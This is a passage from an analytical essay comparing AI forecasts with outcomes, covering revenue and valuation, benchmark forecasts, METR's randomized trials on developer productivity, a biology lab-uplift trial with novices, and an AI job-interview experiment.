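Their productivity forecast is still hard to grade. The scenario has AI nearly doubling the speed of software research on AI by the end of 2026. For coding alone, the estimates they cite range from a 4% speed-up, the bottom of METR's range, to a fourfold one, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part, and the forecasters suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate. The scenario is far too early if the low figure is right, but could be too late if the high one is.

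AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, covers benchmarks, revenue, AI's effect on the speed of research, and public opinion. It will resolve at the end of the year, but revenue is already higher than respondents' assumptions from the last survey would have predicted. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together that is at least $105 billion, whereas anyone who again assumed two- or threefold growth would have forecast $61 billion to $91 billion for the end of December.

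In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company has annual revenue of $55 billion in 2026 and is worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic seems to have passed the revenue figure months ago. The valuation is much further off, at least for OpenAI, which was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September (Reuters, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*).

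Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, has published an interim score for her own 2026 forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalls that her median forecast for METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was clearly too low, and soon afterwards the Forecasting Research Institute panel's medians for the 80% horizon also looked low. In January she had also given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks during 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five others.

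In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judges that by 13 August AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and about on track in making videos and organising events. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, though it was doubtful whether they could write up a result well enough for a top journal. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party unaided, and a wedding for 100 guests was far beyond what AI could manage.

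Mathematics resembles a benchmark, while a wedding depends on venues, caterers and guests. One person's forecasts therefore differ in the direction Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but her forecast was too late for mathematics and roughly right, rather than too early, for the wedding. If her probabilities were accurate, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By her account, around four were done or nearly so with more than four months left. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and she notes that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

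### Opposite errors on impact

| Subject | Metaculus tournament | AI Digest survey for 2025 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Late | Two late, one early, two nearly right | Early on SWE-bench, early or on time on time horizons |
| Company revenue | – | Late | Slightly late for 2025, late for 2026 |
| Share prices or valuations | Slightly early, perhaps by chance | – | Early |
| Public attention | – | Early | Early |
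| Productivity | – | – | Early by the authors' estimate, but very uncertain |

None of the three cases fully shows the pattern of forecasting benchmark results too late and impact too early. The Metaculus forecasters come closest, but their forecasts that were most clearly too early were about computing power and papers. By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had seen systems reach high scores on several benchmarks sooner than expected, and their forecasts were no longer clearly too early or too late. Earlier benchmark forecasts may therefore have been too late partly because forecasters had little experience of how quickly scores could rise, and not only because the questions were about benchmarks.

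The errors in impact forecasts also went in different directions. In the AI Digest survey, revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, while the forecast for public concern was 3.2 times the outcome. Averaging the two forecast-to-outcome ratios on a logarithmic scale would make impact forecasts look about 30% too high, which describes neither forecast accurately. Because there were only two impact questions, replacing one could have reversed the direction of the average error.

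Neither temperament nor incentives explains these errors well. Enthusiasts should have overestimated revenue. The *AI 2027* team wants governments to take fast AI progress seriously, so it would have lost nothing by predicting more of it. Selective quotation can't explain the errors either, since AI Digest kept every answer. The type of question seems to matter, but "benchmark" and "impact" may be the wrong categories.

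It might be more useful to divide the questions by how many people have to change what they do. That could also explain why the 2022 tournament's forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture were too early. AI companies' revenue can multiply because a limited number of firms, many of them software developers, spend much more, even before they know whether the tools make them more productive. Technology becomes the main worry of 2% of Americans only if millions of people rank it above everything else.

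This explanation was devised after the fact and rests on a handful of questions. It also fits valuations badly, since a few investors can raise them overnight. The 2026 survey can test it, because respondents forecast both revenue and the effect of AI on the speed of research. If the explanation is right, they should again be late on revenue. If they are also late on research speed, where staff at a few companies can change their habits quickly, that would support dividing questions by the number of people involved. This second test requires somebody to measure the speed-up well enough to tell whether the forecasts were late.

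## Forecasts of controlled experiments on AI's effects

Revenue and public concern depend on much besides AI, and nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without it. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who uses AI, so any later difference between the groups is due to AI or luck. The organisers can describe the experiment to forecasters in detail and get results within months. Most people who forecast such experiments are academics or superforecasters with no commercial motive. If they also overestimate AI's effects, commercial motives can't fully explain why forecasts predict AI's impact too early.

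### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

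| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The machine-learning experts included employees of leading AI companies, and Becker and colleagues combine their answers with those of academics. Yet the economists, mainly academics and doctoral students, expected AI to save slightly more time than the machine-learning experts did.

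METR also paid most of the experts for accuracy, offering up to $50 minus a penalty that grew with the square of their error. They forecast the ratio of the time tasks took without AI to the time with it. An expert who expected a 38% time saving would have answered 1.61. The actual ratio was 0.84, so that expert would have earned about $20. Because the payment could not fall below zero, the scoring rule was not strictly proper, but it gave nobody a reason to be optimistic.

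Asking for this ratio may have made the experts look slightly more optimistic than they were. An expert who thinks tasks are equally likely to take 0.7 or 1.1 times as long with AI expects an average saving of 10%. The corresponding ratios, 1.43 and 0.91, average 1.17, which converts back to a saving of 14%. A distortion of a few percentage points is too small to explain the 57-point error.

Trust in published research is a more likely cause of the experts' error than an incentive to exaggerate. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI sped up artificial coding tasks by 21% and 56%. The average of those figures is 38.5%, almost exactly what the experts forecast, though this may be a coincidence.

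The developers were much better at judging how long tasks would take than how AI would affect that time. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. Yet even after the trial, they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Executives who estimate AI's past effect on their own firms could make the same mistake.

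### Objections to the trial, and a second one

The study had only sixteen developers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. But even if the true figure were 2%, every group's average forecast would have been at least 26 percentage points too optimistic. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual people.

The setting was also difficult for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. AI might have saved time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. This limits how far the result applies to programming in general, but it does less to excuse the experts' forecasts, because METR had told them about the projects and the developers' experience with AI.

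The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before several better models came out. In preliminary tests by Becker and colleagues, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to these tasks, but they typically left out documentation or important tests that the projects required. Such a solution would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the main function works, but a developer would still have to finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of gap between benchmark scores and usefulness.

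METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The average saving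 is 21.5%, but if she holds back the three, the measured saving will be only 5%. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data using values chosen to favour large speed-ups, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. If that is roughly right, the developers' original forecast was nearly true within a year, while the economists' and machine-learning experts' forecasts were still too high. But a 38% time saving is at the edge of the interval for the returning developers, and people who refused to work without AI may already have been saving that much.

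As AI becomes more useful, it will be harder to find people willing to work without it. Experiments like this one will therefore tend to understate AI's effect, making forecasts look more premature than they were. METR is also using surveys, which it calls a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence (METR, 2026). Those surveys rely on the kind of self-assessment that developers in its first trial got wrong.

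### Beginners in a laboratory

Language models do well on written biology tests. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to study what such scores might mean for the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. (Beating individual virologists, as o3 did, is an easier standard.) The higher figure therefore depends partly on how much a model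 with a high score would help people do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

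Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report forecasts of this trial from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The trial had already started when its organisers approached the Forecasting Research Institute, but the forecasters answered before the results were available. The table shows median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

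| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group overestimated how many people with language models would succeed. The superforecasters were closest, but chance is unlikely to explain even their error. If the true success rate had been 16%, a trial of this size would produce four or fewer successes only about once in 300 attempts.

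The trial provides much weaker evidence on whether the forecasters overestimated the difference that AI makes, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes all the ratios in the table. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

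By that estimate, the virologists were the most accurate about AI's effect, although their forecasts were furthest from the result in both columns. They mainly erred by expecting far too much of beginners, with or without AI. These estimates are ratios of group medians, so they may not match any individual's forecast. The differences between groups are also uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, though the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasts.

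The same kind of help makes a large difference in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with language models did better than those without on seven of eight biology benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert scores. In the laboratory, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The people with language models still got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, so a longer trial might have found a clearer benefit.

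The forecasters sharply lowered their expectations after learning the result. They had originally expected a success rate of 27% for 2025. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median forecast was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. These new forecasts could be too low if models' usefulness in the laboratory improves as quickly as their test scores have.

### Job interviews

In a much larger experiment, people in the affected profession underestimated AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

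Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed expected AI-led interviews to be of lower quality. About half expected the same rate of job offers, and a third expected fewer. About half thought the people hired would be less likely to stay. In fact, 9.73% of the applicants assigned to AI received offers, 12% more than the 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The applicants assigned to AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later.

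The recruiters may have had a motive to make a late forecast, since the AI was doing part of their job. Or they may have judged honestly from experience and underestimated how well a machine could follow an interview guide. The reported answers mostly give the direction of the expected effect but not its size, so we can't tell whether the recruiters were slightly or very wrong.

The offers are an imperfect measure of interview quality because the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and scored those applicants higher than the ones they had interviewed themselves. Recruiters could less easily influence how long people stayed in the job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, but he and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance.

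The job may explain why AI did better here than in the other two experiments. The interviews followed a fixed list of topics, and a person checked each interview before making a decision. Applicants didn't have to learn to use a new tool, whereas the programmers and the laboratory beginners had to decide when to ask the AI for help and whether to trust its answers.

### Do forecasters overestimate everything?

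Overestimating experimental effects is common outside AI. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results. The platform received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, but the average forecasts helped predict which effects would be larger.

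The programming and laboratory forecasts could therefore be early partly because people tend to expect any treatment to work. The error on the programming trial was too large for slight general optimism to explain, but the comparison with other subjects still matters because only three AI experiments are available. A fair test would compare forecasts for AI experiments with forecasts for other experiments that used the same measure and had a similar chance of success.

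DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate. This fits the findings that the economists did about as well as the machine-learning experts and that the virologists did poorly. But people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, so it can matter which individuals make the forecasts even when their profession does not.

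Two groups in these experiments made the opposite error elsewhere. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted that AI would reach benchmark results later than it did, but in 2025 they overestimated how well beginners would do with language models. Machine-learning researchers gave dates that were too late for several language tasks in 2022, but the experts whom METR consulted greatly overestimated how much time AI would save programmers. A real difference between the two kinds of question would produce this pattern, and neither group had an obvious commercial reason for it, apart from the experts who worked at AI companies. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same people's forecasts, because the individuals were probably mostly different and the forecasts were a few years apart.

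### From a task to an economy

A forecaster could predict an experiment's result correctly and still be wrong about AI's effect on the economy. Suppose AI reduces the time for programming tasks by 20%, programmers spend half their working hours on such tasks, and half of all programmers use AI. The profession saves 5% of its hours (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If programmers work 2% of all hours in the economy, the total saving is 0.1%. The experiment doesn't measure adoption or the share of suitable work, and a forecaster who misjudged either would get the total wrong.

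Experiments can also miss benefits. Some developers in METR's second trial said they chose different kinds of tasks when they could use AI, and some worked on something else while an agent was running. Comparing time spent on a fixed task doesn't count projects that nobody would have started without AI.

Gains for one company may not mean gains for the whole economy either. If AI interviews help a recruiter find people who stay longer, some of those people would otherwise have worked for a competitor. Even an experiment with 70,000 applicants can't show what would happen if every recruiter used AI interviews.

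The biggest difference is that these experiments tested the AI of a particular year, while a forecast of productivity in 2030 is also a forecast of how much AI will improve by then.
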